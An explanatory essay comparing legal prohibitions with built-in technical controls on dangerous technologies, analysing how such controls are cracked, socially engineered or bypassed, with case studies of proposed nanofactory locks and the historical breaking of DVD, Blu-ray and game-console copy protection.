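# Legal bans and built-in technical controls on dangerous technology: can the controls be cracked or talked around?

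## How a legal ban differs from a built-in control

Governments have two broad ways to stop people from doing harm with a machine. They can ban the harmful use and punish those who break the ban, or they can require machines to be built to prevent it. Road traffic rules use both. A driver can break a speed limit and risk a fine, but a speed limiter stops the vehicle from going faster. In the European Union, lorries over 3.5 tonnes have limiters set to a maximum of 90 km/h, which work whether or not police are present.

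A speed limit is a legal prohibition, a rule that forbids an act people can still commit and that a court may punish. A speed limiter in a car is a technical control, a feature of a device or system that prevents an act or makes it harder. The difference matters most for dual-use technologies, which have both valuable peaceful uses and seriously harmful ones. A government rarely wants to ban such a technology outright, and it may not be able to wait for the harm before it acts. Engineers have built or proposed technical controls for nuclear weapons, DNA synthesis, 3D printers and AI chips. The most ambitious proposal is for a nanofactory, a hypothetical machine that would assemble products from molecules and refuse any design an authority had not approved. In each case, the practical problem is how hard the control is to defeat and whether anybody notices. It may also be easier to fool the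 people in charge than to attack the machine.

The word "regulation" causes some confusion here. In politics it usually means rules that the state makes. In engineering a regulator is a part that keeps a machine within bounds, as a thermostat does for a boiler, and some writers on dangerous technology use "regulation" in this sense and contrast it with "law". Legal scholars often use the word more broadly still. In *The Death of Law*, William Lucy borrows Roger Brownsword's definition, which covers any instrument, legal or not and governmental or not, that somebody designs to channel the behaviour of a group. By that definition, a speed limit and a speed limiter are both tools of regulation.

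### Lessig's code and Brownsword's technological management

The modern discussion began with the internet. In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), the American law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that the internet's openness was a product of design, and that people could change the design. He was answering a belief, common in the 1990s, that governments could not control behaviour online. He listed four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and what he called architecture. A law against driving faster than 55 miles an hour works through the threat of punishment afterwards. Norms also work through later punishment, but by a community. Markets constrain through price. Architecture is the world as a person finds it, such as a wall he cannot see through, and it constrains him without a threat. Online, the architecture is code, meaning the hardware and software that make some actions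 possible and others impossible.

Lessig (2006), in *Code 2.0*, compares two ways to prevent the theft of car radios. A legislature could raise the penalty to life in prison, which might well stop the thefts. Or manufacturers could lock each radio electronically to one car, so that it no longer works once a thief removes it. The lock is probably cheaper than the prisons and avoids a barbaric sentence for a small crime. Lessig does not think cost always settles the matter, though. Life in prison for a parking offence might be the cheapest way to clear the streets, since very few people would serve the sentence before everyone else complied, but it would still be unjust.

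He also points out that a legislature can combine the two tools by ordering manufacturers to change a product's design instead of regulating its users. There are few manufacturers, they are easy to find, and they have money at stake, so a government can supervise them even though it could never supervise millions of users. Most technical controls in use today came from laws that bind manufacturers.

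Two later critics object to how much this picture relies on commerce. *Demystifying Lessig* (Mayer-Schonberger, 2008) argues that an emphasis on market choices turns social problems into separate individual decisions. *Digisprudence* (Diver, 2022) makes the related complaint that Lessig's remedy was largely openness about code, which tells us little about how companies actually write it.

In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, Brownsword (2019) calls the harder kind of control "technological management". This means designing products, places or processes to exclude certain actions that would otherwise be subject only to rules, or to take people out of the activity altogether. Technological management changes what people can do, rather than setting out what they ought to do, as rules do. It also acts entirely beforehand, whereas legal rules mostly respond after a wrong, with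 punishment or compensation.

Brownsword places technologies on a spectrum from soft to hard. A speed camera is soft because it makes speeding more likely to be detected but doesn't prevent it. A hard technology removes the option, and his example is a 2019 European proposal for devices that would keep new cars within the speed limit. The version that reached all new cars in July 2024 is much softer, because the driver can override it or switch it off. Public resistance can weaken a control even when the safety case is strong. In 1974 the US Congress rejected an interlock that would have immobilised a car until its occupants fastened their seat belts. The Department of Transportation had estimated that it would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year.

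The closure of London's Gatwick airport shortly before Christmas 2018 shows why built-in controls tempt governments. Flights stopped for two days after reports of a drone near the airfield. Rules already banned flying there, and the government added new police powers and a no-fly zone that reached three miles from an airport. Others wanted drones whose software would keep them out. Lucy, in *Law School 2061*, a review of two of Brownsword's books, uses the episode to identify two weaknesses in every rule. A rule is lax, because it leaves room to disobey, and indirect, because it has to work through the offender's reasoning. Even if the police caught every offender, the offence would already have happened. A closed airport is a nuisance, but if the technology is a weapon that can kill a city, this is close to a decisive argument for prevention.

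### Objections and replies

The clearest loss in moving from a legal ban to a built-in control is discretion. A police officer who stops a speeding car can wave it on if there is a woman in labour in the back, but a speed limiter can't make that exception. Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the Cato Institute, makes the same point about speed bumps, which enforce a 25-mile-an-hour limit effectively but can cause deaths when they delay an ambulance. Security engineers would call the ambulance a false positive, a harmless use that a control blocks by mistake. Any control that has to tell good uses from bad ones will produce some false positives.

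A second objection is that code leaves less room for argument than law does. The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt stresses that modern law consists of written text, which people have to interpret, so they can dispute its meaning in court. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) describes her view that control by code breaks this dependence on interpretation, and how she looks for ways to build room for contestation back into the technology. Diver goes further, holding that nobody should release code that fails minimum standards of legitimacy. He calls the unreflective rule-following that code can impose on people "computational legalism". Because a program acts immediately and at scale, the scrutiny has to come while designers are still writing it. He wants code to include choice, transparency, delay and oversight, with contestability as the overarching requirement.

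Appeals desks and emergency overrides make a built-in control less secure, because a dishonest applicant can try to persuade the people who run them. Removing every override makes the control harder to talk around, but it will eventually block a real emergency use, such as an ambulance. There doesn't seem to be a way to avoid both problems completely.

Lucy's own worry is about losing the choice to obey. He finds technological management almost irresistible in any single case, and he predicts that it will end law as we know it before 2061. But he compares human agency to playing the piano, a skill that people keep only through practice, which includes the chance of going wrong. If design removes that chance everywhere, people's capacity to judge and choose may wither.

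Brownsword accepts part of this. In Lucy's account, he holds that regulators have a first duty to protect the conditions on which human existence and agency depend, and that this duty limits how far they may resort to technological management. Brownsword (2016), in *Technological management and the rule of law*, had already asked how the traditional tests of lawful government might apply to a managed environment, including whether a measure abuses regulatory power. Putting this duty first can also support a hard control, because it makes a lock on a device that threatens the conditions of human existence easier to defend than a lock on a golf cart. Lucy's objection is also weaker for such devices, since it concerns controls that spread through daily life, and requiring a code for a nuclear warhead will not make people lose the habit of moral choice.

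Ződi and Bódig reply that the critics overstate how much law disappears. In Brownsword's example, a golf cart that cannot leave its path replaces a rule telling golfers where to drive. The golfers no longer have a decision to make, but somebody still chose the settings, owns the carts and is responsible for both, so the duties have moved from users to designers and owners. Ződi and Bódig see this as a continuation of the detailed safety rules that states have long imposed on buildings, vehicles and industrial processes, and they call the "death of law" thesis premature at best. They seem to be right on the facts, since even the lorry's limiter rests on legal duties, which fall on the companies that build and run lorries. But the critics' question remains, because a much smaller group now decides what a machine may do, and everyone else depends on that group's honesty and competence.

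### Cracking, social engineering and going around

Lucy notes that the hardware and software used in technological management are fallible and vulnerable to attack, though writers on the subject often describe it as making an act impossible. He adds that few of the people subject to such a system have the means to examine it, let alone undermine it, so successful attacks tend to come from specialists. Other people can still do harm if a specialist shares the result of an attack with them.

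Cracking means defeating a control by attacking its hardware, software or cryptography. Most people picture this when they imagine a control failing, and engineers spend most of their effort preventing it.

Social engineering means getting past a control by deceiving or corrupting the people who run it. Nearly every control has an approval authority, which is a person, office or server that decides what the machine may do. An attacker may lie to a help desk, present false paperwork or bribe a clerk. The machine then receives a genuine approval and behaves as its designers intended. Better cryptography does not prevent this, and the attack may leave no damage for an inspector to find.

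Going around a control means getting the forbidden capability from a source that never had the control. By May 2019, according to Britain's air traffic service, most modern high-end drones had software to keep them away from airports, so a person could avoid the control by using an older or cheaper drone. Lessig gives another example in his history of encryption, the scrambling of messages so that outsiders cannot read them. When the United States restricted encryption software, technically minded people called the rules silly because anybody could get the code from many places on the internet. They could get it themselves, but Netscape and IBM would not sell software in breach of US rules, so the restrictions substantially slowed the spread of encryption in ordinary commercial products.

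Lessig draws a general lesson from cases like this one: "Locks can be picked, but that does not mean locks are useless." A control that holds back most people most of the time can change how a whole society behaves. Such a control works well when the harm grows with the number of offenders, as with speeding or music piracy, but poorly when one offender who gets around it can do unbearable harm.

### Tampering and the rating of attacks

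Engineers distinguish three kinds of tamper protection. Tamper resistance makes interference hard, for example through a strong casing or a chip whose secrets are difficult to read. Tamper evidence makes interference leave a visible trace, like the broken ring on a medicine bottle. Tamper response makes the device react to interference, for instance by erasing its secret keys when somebody opens the case. The US federal standard for cryptographic equipment, FIPS 140, uses all three. It requires tamper response at its higher levels, while a seal is enough at lower ones.

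Tamper resistance weakens as tools get cheaper. Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the device, and a seal in the owner's own basement may go unchecked for a long time. Tamper response can trigger by accident and destroy a device that nobody attacked, so designers have a reason to make it less sensitive than would be ideal for security.

Security evaluators need a precise way to rate how hard an attack is. The most widely used scheme belongs to the Common Criteria, an international standard under which laboratories test products such as smart cards and network equipment. Following its evaluation manual, evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points. The general scale in version 3.1 of the manual is as follows.

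| Factor | Easiest case | Hardest case with a score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | a day or less: 0 | more than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | layman: 0 | experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0 | critical secrets of the maker: 11 |
| Access to the product | unlimited: 0 | difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | several kinds of custom-built tools: 9 |

A total below 10 means an attacker with "basic" potential could succeed. The potential needed is "enhanced-basic" from 10 to 13, "moderate" from 14 to 19, "high" from 20 to 24, and "beyond high" from 25 upwards. For example, an attack that takes one expert (6 points) up to a month (4), with restricted documents (3), easy access to the device (1) and specialised equipment (4), scores 18, which is moderate.

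If the expert then publishes the method with a simple tool, a layman can repeat the attack in an afternoon using public information and standard equipment. The score falls to 1, even though the device has not changed. A rating therefore describes a particular attack on a particular date, and it can drop sharply overnight. For this reason, smart card evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. The gap between the two scores is the break-once problem, familiar to makers of discs and game consoles, in which one success becomes easy for everyone to copy.

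The scale is also limited to attacks on the product, and evaluations commonly assume that the administrators are honest. A device can earn the highest rating even if a confident liar could deceive the office that issues its approvals.

### When does a break pay?

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that an offender weighs the expected gain from a crime against the expected punishment. A simple version of his idea shows what a technical control adds. Let G be the gain from the forbidden act, p the chance that the authorities catch and convict the offender, and F the penalty in the same units as the gain. Under law alone, a calculating person offends if

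G > p × F.

With a technical control in the way, the person must also pay C, the cost of the break, and offends only if

G > C + p × F.

Say the gain is €1,000, the penalty €10,000 and the chance of conviction 2%. The expected penalty is €200, so the offence pays. A control that costs at least €800 to break would remove the profit. So would a fivefold increase in the penalty, to €50,000, or enough policing to raise the chance of conviction to 10%. Which of these is cheapest will vary from case to case, and this is more or less Lessig's point about the radios. (His radio lock in fact works on a different term. It lowers G, because a stolen radio that plays nothing is worth little.)

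The formula is crude, but it shows why the law alone cannot deter some people. Those who expect to die in the attempt, or who live where no court can reach them, give F no weight. For them p × F is zero, so only C can deter them. C is the cost of the cheapest way to get the result, so a manufacturer who doubles the cost of cracking a control gains nothing if a €50 bribe works just as well or an uncontrolled machine is on sale second-hand. A control can also raise p, because a broken seal or an automatic report makes conviction more likely, even when the control is easy to break.

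The model leaves out the many people who obey a law because they think they should, and the many who would break one on impulse but would never make the effort to defeat a device. Because of these two groups, real controls look more effective than the formula suggests, but that is little reassurance against a determined attacker.

For a dangerous technology the average person's calculation is in any case less important than the number of people who try. Suppose n attackers work independently and each has the same chance q of a break that nobody notices. The chance that one of them fails is 1 − q, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − q)^n, and the chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

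1 − (1 − q)^n.

If q, the chance that a given attacker breaks the control unnoticed, is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, then the chance of at least one unnoticed break is about 10% with 1,000 attackers, 63% with 10,000, and over 99% with 50,000. That value of q would be excellent for a speed limiter, but if a single success can bring catastrophe, the control will almost certainly fail once enough people attack it. To keep the risk below 1% against 10,000 attackers, q would have to be about one in a million.

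These figures assume that attempts are independent, which rarely holds exactly. At the opposite extreme, the design has a one in ten thousand chance of containing a flaw that every attacker will find, and otherwise contains none. The chance of at least one break then stays at one in ten thousand however many people try, but if one attacker succeeds, they all do. Real cases fall between these extremes. Attackers share tools and learn from one another's failures, which raises q over time, while makers repair the weaknesses they hear about, which lowers it. Attackers also differ in skill, and one well-funded intelligence service may be more likely to break a control than thousands of hobbyists. Nobody can measure q for a machine that hasn't been built, so the nearest substitute is the record of controls that people have already attacked.

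## The nanofactory that builds only approved designs

Nobody has built a nanofactory, so it has no such record. It is still a good place to begin, because the people who designed its controls could build in any lock they liked before the first machine left the laboratory, and they feared an unlocked machine enough to accept a good deal of inconvenience.

### What a nanofactory would be

Molecular manufacturing means making products by using a computer to control where molecules are placed, so that every atom ends up where the design puts it. A nanofactory would be a self-contained machine that did this on a large enough scale to make useful objects, including more nanofactories. Neither a nanofactory nor any general system for molecular manufacturing exists. "Nanotechnology" is a much broader term. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation, notes that carbon nanotubes, folded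 DNA and scanning tunnelling microscopes all count as nanotechnology, but none of them allows the programmable manufacture of large structures.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea that engineers could learn to build molecules as precisely as living cells do, but with a much wider range of materials. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) distinguishes several machines that people have confused in public discussion. An assembler guides chemical reactions, a factory coordinates many machines and their supplies, and a self-replicating system makes a working copy of itself. A machine can be one of these without being the others. A chip plant, for example, is a factory that doesn't copy itself. Most of the danger comes from combining general-purpose assembly and self-replication in one machine.

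Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small think-tank, published a detailed design for such a box. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003), he calculates that one device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to make a gram of material. His factory therefore has more than 100,000 trillion tiny "fabricators" working at once. Each makes a block 200 nanometres wide, smaller than a bacterium, containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. Robotic arms join eight blocks into one twice as wide, bigger arms join eight of those, and after 19 doublings the product is about 10 centimetres across. The machine would be roughly a metre long, weigh 9.4 kg without its coolant and make 4 kg of diamond-like material every three hours. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) add that products could unfold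 after leaving the factory, so it could make things much larger than itself.

Phoenix assumed that somebody would first invent the fabricator, and nobody has. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the chemistry has come. At a company in Ottawa, the team used a modified scanning tunnelling microscope to place carbon atoms on silicon, two at a time, at four degrees above absolute zero. Their largest pattern is an X made of 18 carbon atoms. Depending on the step, between 84% and 97% of their attempts gave the intended result. Even at 97%, a run of 100 placements would come out perfect only about one time in twenty, and one of Phoenix's blocks could need hundreds of millions.

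Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, calls the Ottawa result a step closer to a molecular assembler but not yet the leap. Automation may speed up progress. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Still, forecasts in this field have a poor record. Rawstern's (2003) interview with Phoenix, in *All About Bootstrapping*, included the prediction that a nanofactory would probably arrive within the lifetimes of people then in their fifties, who are now in their seventies and early eighties.

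### Sealed laboratories and limited assemblers

Drexler warned early on that self-copying machines could escape control. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he wrote that dangerous replicators "could easily be too tough, small, and rapidly spreading to stop". In *Engines of Creation* he also described the extreme case, "grey goo", in which tiny machines eat the natural environment to make more of themselves. He proposed two safeguards in the book, the sealed assembler laboratory and the limited assembler.

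A sealed assembler laboratory is a microscopic workspace inside a thick wall. A researcher outside can build anything in it, even something deliberately dangerous, but can get only information out. Drexler returned to the idea with Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, has put online. The book argues that a few cubic microns would be a roomy laboratory for molecular machines, and that for a device a micron across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick around a person. A spark of static electricity could incinerate everything inside, so a laboratory could easily destroy its contents if someone tried to open it.

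Limited assemblers, special-purpose machines that make approved products and cannot copy themselves, would do the manufacturing outside the sealed laboratories. *Unbounding the Future* divides everything into experimental devices, which stay in those laboratories, and approved products, which could be anything from running shoes to personal supercomputers. Once a design had passed inspection, limited assemblers could make the product cheap and plentiful. The book calls for loose boundaries that rarely get in the way of legitimate work, arguing that very tight rules would drive people underground.

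The sealed laboratory looks like a strong defence against accidents but a weaker one against malice, because it lets out only information, which is mostly what a weapon designer wants from it. Someone could perfect a weapon inside and leave with the plans. The book also promises customers the secrecy of a Swiss bank, which would make it harder for a regulator to learn what they had been working on. The plans would be useless without a machine to build from them, so safety against a malicious researcher depends almost entirely on the limited assemblers.

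Drexler and his co-authors did not expect the controls to hold forever. In the version the Foresight Institute publishes, they write that it is wise to assume "someone, somewhere, somehow" will eventually escape regulation and make novel weapons. They think the chief purpose of regulation is to give people time to build defences such as artificial immune systems. They say that building these defences is by far the greatest challenge they discuss, and that failure could mean disaster.

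### Phoenix and Treder's controlled factory

Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, were more confident. They were also willing to drop a restriction that Drexler had relied on, because they wanted ordinary people to own factories that could copy themselves. They argued that self-copying would make manufacturing capacity almost free and get aid to disaster areas quickly, and that withholding the technology would create a black market and encourage independent projects to build uncontrolled factories.

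Their solution starts by distinguishing the factory from its products. A car built by a nanofactory could not turn into grey goo any more than a steel car could, so regulators could judge most products much as they do now. The factory is the dangerous object because it could build weapons or an unrestricted factory. They reasoned that a factory that builds only approved designs is safe to own, and that a copy of it is as safe as the original.

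The nanofactory's physical layout helps limit it to approved designs. The fabricators are fixed inside the machine, depend on its power supply and cannot work alone. All instructions enter through a single interface, so the lock goes on that interface.

The simplest control is to build each nanofactory with a fixed library of safe designs and no way for the owner to add others. Phoenix and Treder thought this fairly reliable but not very useful, and they recognized that someone might take the machine apart and reprogram the library. They preferred to connect every nanofactory to a central controller.

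When a householder wants a bicycle, the factory sends the controller a request for permission, as it must for every job. The controller finds the bicycle in its library and sends the design with a digital signature, a code that lets a machine check that a file came unaltered from the holder of a secret key. The factory checks the signature, then builds the bicycle. It will not build a file from anywhere else, because that file has no valid signature. Each design can also carry its own conditions. A medical tool might require a doctor's request, a commercial design might require payment, and an unfinished prototype might be restricted to its inventor.

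The factory also reports on its own condition and can alert the controller as soon as the owner starts to open the case. In the strictest version, the factory needs a continuous connection and permanently disables itself if the connection drops. The controller can shut down every factory of a given model if somebody discovers a flaw in that model. A physical cable would reveal each factory's location, so the controller could withhold a product in countries that ban it.

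Phoenix and Treder wanted the public, including children, to be able to invent things, so new products need a different safeguard. Designers would work with ready-made blocks of a billion atoms, 1,000 on a side. A block might hold a tiny motor or a computer, but none would contain machinery for assembling molecules. Software would check each design for stored energy, strength and computing power, and could approve many simple products by itself. More powerful products would need a designer with an engineering certificate, which any responsible adult could obtain, and most would go through a safety assessment like today's.

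Block size gives less protection than Phoenix and Treder suggest. They write that blocks of this size would be too big for the molecular manipulation that nanomanufacturing requires. But Phoenix chose 200-nanometre blocks for his own factory partly because one block could hold an entire molecular assembler, and a diamond block 1,000 atoms on a side is nearly as big. The safeguard is therefore the list of permitted block types, and how well it works depends on whoever keeps the list.

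### Is the control "virtually unbreakable"?

Phoenix and Treder conclude that the control structure can apparently be made "virtually unbreakable" with technologies already in use in 2003. They cite the cryptography in smart cards and digital mobile phones, and its coming use in digital rights management, the software that stops people from copying films and music. But in 1998, researchers in California cloned the smart card that identifies a digital phone to its network. A good signature scheme can make forging a design practically impossible, but it doesn't prevent someone from altering the hardware that checks the signature or stealing the signing key.

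Their better argument is about detection. A continuously connected factory could report tampering in real time, and they say that failed attempts would result in the immediate arrest of the perpetrator. A short calculation shows how much this would help if it worked. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds unnoticed, and d the chance that it ends in capture. Otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again at the same odds. If P is the chance of succeeding before capture, then

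P = s + (1 − s − d) × P, which gives P = s/(s + d).

With s fixed at 1%, the results are as follows.

| Chance of capture per attempt (d) | Chance of success before capture (P) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100%, given enough time |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 99% | 1% |

Phoenix and Treder are right that reporting greatly reduces an attacker's chance of success. Without it, an attacker who has a 1% chance on each attempt and keeps trying will eventually succeed, after 100 attempts on average. Making each attempt ten times less likely to work would only raise that average to 1,000. If each attempt instead carries a 50% chance of capture, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to about 2%.

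Even perfect reporting can't push that chance below s, because the first attempt may be the one that works. If each attacker has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 35 independent attackers succeeds is about 50%, and with 100 attackers it is 86%. A machine that millions of people keep at home would surely attract more than 100. Detection therefore has to be combined with a very small s, and Phoenix and Treder don't estimate s.

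There are reasons to doubt that d would be as high as 50%. Some attackers have no reason to fear the police. Phoenix and Treder list hostile governments among the threats, and a government's police will not arrest the staff of its own laboratory. Attackers can also learn a lot without risk by taking apart a factory that has permanently disabled itself, and so can no longer report anything, before they tamper with a working one.

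Outages are a harder problem for the design. Cables break and networks fail, so most disconnections would be accidental, and police would soon ignore a controller that called them every time. Permanent shutdown is less wasteful here than in most machines, because a neighbour's factory could make a replacement in half a day or less. But if a storm or an earthquake cut off a whole region, the neighbours' factories would shut down too, just when people would want the emergency aid that Phoenix and Treder promise. A relief agency would ask, with good reason, for factories that keep working offline for a week, but an attacker who obtained one could then run it for a week without its work being reported.

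The most important gap is social engineering, which reports on the machine's condition don't detect. Phoenix and Treder partly concede this when they write that product approval "depends to some extent on human institutions". If someone posed as a doctor, or passed off a weapon component as a farm tool, the factory would have no tampering to report. In the formula, d may be close to zero for this kind of attack. An approval office rejects many honest applicants, so a rejection is not evidence of a crime, and a liar can revise the application and resubmit it. The office could raise d by checking identities and comparing rejected applications, but this would put honest inventors under suspicion.

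### What one unlocked machine could do

Phoenix and Treder write that anyone who got past the control could "make an unrestricted, unsafe nanofactory, and distribute copies of it". This makes the break-once problem unusually severe because, unlike a cracked games console, an unlocked nanofactory could build more unlocked nanofactories.

The usual example is the factory in Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which could duplicate itself in an hour. If every copy also makes copies, the number doubles each hour, and one machine becomes 2^24, or about 16.8 million, in a day. If the authorities took six hours to reach the first machine, 63 others would already exist.

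That figure is an upper bound, since it ignores materials and power. Phoenix estimates that a nanofactory would use about 140 kWh for each kilogram it makes, so a copy of his 9.4 kg machine would take about 1,300 kWh, roughly half the electricity a typical British home uses in a year. The last hour of the one-day scenario would require about three times as much electricity as the world's power stations generate in an hour. Someone would also have to supply the raw material for the machines, which would weigh about 158,000 tonnes in total.

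Phoenix's own design is also slower. It needs three or four production cycles of three hours each to duplicate itself, although he calls the three-hour figure "plausible, though not defensible". At twelve hours per copy, one machine would become four after a day, about 16,000 after a week and 16.8 million on the twelfth day. That rate requires nearly 200 kW for each machine. A British house with a 100-amp connection can draw about 23 kW, enough for one copy every two and a half days, regardless of how many machines it contains. To make copies faster, the owner would have to spread the machines over many buildings, and an electricity company might notice the demand before a nanotechnology inspector found them.

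These limits are valuable because they would give the authorities days or weeks instead of hours, but they apply only to copying the hardware. If a million households already owned locked factories of the same model and somebody published an easy way to unlock them, those households would not need to wait for copies. The blueprint for an unrestricted factory would also be easy to share, since Phoenix puts the file for his own at around 100 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Remote shutdown would be most useful at this point, provided that the controller learned of the method before many owners had used it, because a factory that is already unlocked might not respond to a shutdown order.

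### Craver's nanoblocks

In *Safer Molecular Manufacturing through Nanoblocks* (2006), an essay for a task force that Phoenix and Treder's centre had set up, Tom Craver suggested that the machines in general use should assemble only nanoblocks made and supplied by others. These machines would contain no fabricators and could not build anything molecule by molecule. Phoenix and Treder's factory would have that dangerous ability, but a lock would restrict its use.

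An attacker who took full control of a block-assembling machine could make it assemble blocks in forbidden ways, but could not make it produce new kinds of block. The machine might build others like itself, but the doubling would end when the supply of blocks ran out, and a supplier would notice a customer who suddenly ordered enough for a thousand machines.

Users might not lose much if their machine only joined ready-made blocks. In Phoenix's design, moving blocks through all the assembly stages takes only a few seconds, while making them takes hours and almost all of the energy. A machine that only joined blocks could therefore be quicker than a full nanofactory and far easier to cool. This should make the scheme more popular than most safety measures and give people less reason to attack it.

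Other designs try to leave the dangerous ability incomplete. Freitas and Merkle describe a "vitamin architecture", in which a self-copying machine depends on an artificial ingredient that doesn't occur in nature, and a "broadcast architecture", in which it depends on instructions sent from outside. They believe these methods eliminate almost any possibility of replication outside a highly artificial setting. The Foresight Guidelines, a voluntary code from 2000 that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, include both methods, along with encrypted blueprints, audit trails and built-in expiry dates. The two architectures seem well suited to preventing accidents, because a machine that escaped into a forest would lack the vitamin or instructions it needed to copy itself. But a determined person could try to buy or make the vitamin, or transmit his own instructions. Craver's machine would be harder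 to restore to full power, because its owner would have to supply an entire molecular manufacturing system.

Building a fabricator from nanoblocks would be possible in principle, because a machine's parts can be much larger than the things it moves. Cowie and colleagues demonstrate this with a laboratory microscope that positions pairs of atoms. A skilled group could presumably build good instruments of this kind from nanoblocks and try to work up to a fabricator. Phoenix calculates that going from one working assembler to a full-sized factory would take at least 40 days, even if every design worked the first time. But the group would be going around the control by doing its own research project, which most people who might crack a lock could not do.

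Craver's scheme doesn't solve the problem of dangerous products. Someone could still use harmless blocks to build a harmful machine, such as a small armed drone or a swarm of hidden cameras, just as they could use ordinary steel to make a gun. To prevent this, the block assembler would need its own locked list of approved designs. Breaking that lock would be less disastrous than breaking the lock on a full nanofactory, because it would release some weapons but not the means to make every kind. It would still be a serious failure for a government worried about assassinations or mass surveillance.

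The plants that make the blocks would still have the full molecular ability, but there might be dozens of them instead of millions, few enough for guards and inspectors to watch. If each potential attacker has a one in ten thousand chance of succeeding unnoticed, cutting their number from 10,000 to 100 lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to about 1%. But the remaining 100 would include the plants' own engineers and managers, who, unlike typical householders, could add a forbidden block type to the production list without breaking anything. Outsiders would also have good reason to bribe or deceive them.

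## Copy protection on discs and game consoles

When Phoenix and Treder called their factory's lock "virtually unbreakable", they cited the cryptography that was about to go into copy protection. Copy protection also provides the longest public record of locks held by the people they restrain. Since the 1990s, film studios and electronics companies have put such locks into hundreds of millions of homes, where owners can take the machines apart in private, with no time limit.

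### Why the player has to contain the secret

Encryption usually protects a message from eavesdroppers, who lack the key that the sender and receiver have. A film on a disc is harder to protect because the studio wants the customer to watch it but not copy it, which makes the customer both receiver and eavesdropper. The disc holds the film in scrambled form, and the player has to unscramble it. A player that works without a connection must therefore contain the key, or everything needed to work it out, though the manufacturer can hide the key in a chip or disguise it in software.

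Longer encryption keys don't do much to protect discs. The Content Scramble System (CSS), which protects DVDs, has a 40-bit key with about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Its successor on Blu-ray and HD DVD, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), has a 128-bit key with about 3 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to try. AACS was still cracked sooner after its release, because people could look for the key inside a machine they owned instead of guessing it.

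Game consoles are somewhat easier to protect. A console mainly has to check that each game carries the manufacturer's digital signature, which requires only a public key. The manufacturer can keep the secret signing key at headquarters, so an owner who reads all the data stored in the console still can't sign a game. But the owner can try to alter the console to accept unsigned software. A nanofactory that relied on signatures would have much the same strength and weakness.

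### How long the locks held

CSS, which scrambles DVDs, arrived with the first discs in about 1996. In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two people who have stayed anonymous released DeCSS, a free program that unscrambled them. CSS had no way to cancel a leaked key, so it stayed broken. In July 2026 volunteers were still updating free software that opens DVDs.

The designers of AACS knew this history, but in January 2005, before its specification was public, readers of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* voted it one of the technologies most likely to fail. The first discs protected by AACS went on sale in spring 2006, and a program for unscrambling them appeared that December. In February 2007 somebody published a key that unlocked every disc released up to then.

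Consoles have mostly done no better. *Playstation 3 Hacking*, a 2010 blog post by a programmer who had spoken on the subject at a hackers' congress, lists 13 locked devices, including phones and music players. It gives the time to the first crack for 12 of them. Eleven were cracked within a year, including the iPad, which took one day. The table combines some of these figures with later cases.

| System | Launch | Held for | After the break |
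| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DVD | 1996 | about 3 years | no repair |
| HD DVD and Blu-ray | 2006 | under 9 months | new keys, which also leaked |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | about a year | an update closed the flaw |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | repeated updates and new breaks |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | nearly 4 years | Sony repaired the first break but not the second |
| Xbox One | 2013 | over 12 years | no repair for the 2013 model |
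| Switch 2 | 2025 | 16 months | an update closed the flaw after 19 days |

These times end when someone announced a break, so the locks may have failed earlier. One reader of the blog post claimed that pirates already had a version of an early Xbox break when hobbyists published theirs. In most of these cases, the public learned of the break because the people who made it wanted credit or customers. Someone who broke a lock to build a weapon would have good reason to keep quiet, and we can't estimate from this record how often such a person would be caught.

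### The break-once problem

Four Microsoft researchers described the general difficulty of copy protection in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002). They assume that some users will always obtain a widely sold film, song or program in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link these people to one another. Copy protection therefore has to stop every capable attacker, because one success can supply everyone else with copies. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), a blog post about the paper, calls this "break once, infringe anywhere".

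The costs show how lopsided the contest is. Let K be the cost of the first break, N the number of people who use the result, and c what each of them pays to get it. The average cost per user is

K/N + c.

If cracking a copy protection system for the first time takes €100,000 worth of an expert's time and a million people use the crack, each person's share is 10 cents. Protection that takes ten times as much work to crack raises that share to one euro, which will not put many people off.

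Biddle and colleagues call a system "BOBE-weak", for "break once, break everywhere", if a method that breaks one machine works on all the others. CSS is their standard example, because the code that defeated it spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts. In a "BOBE-strong" system, whatever an attacker learns from one machine is useless on the next, so the full K applies to every owner. Giving each machine its own keys brings a system closer to this. Biddle and colleagues point out that a broadcaster's exposure to piracy grows in proportion to the number of customers who share a key, which made cable companies safer than satellite companies.

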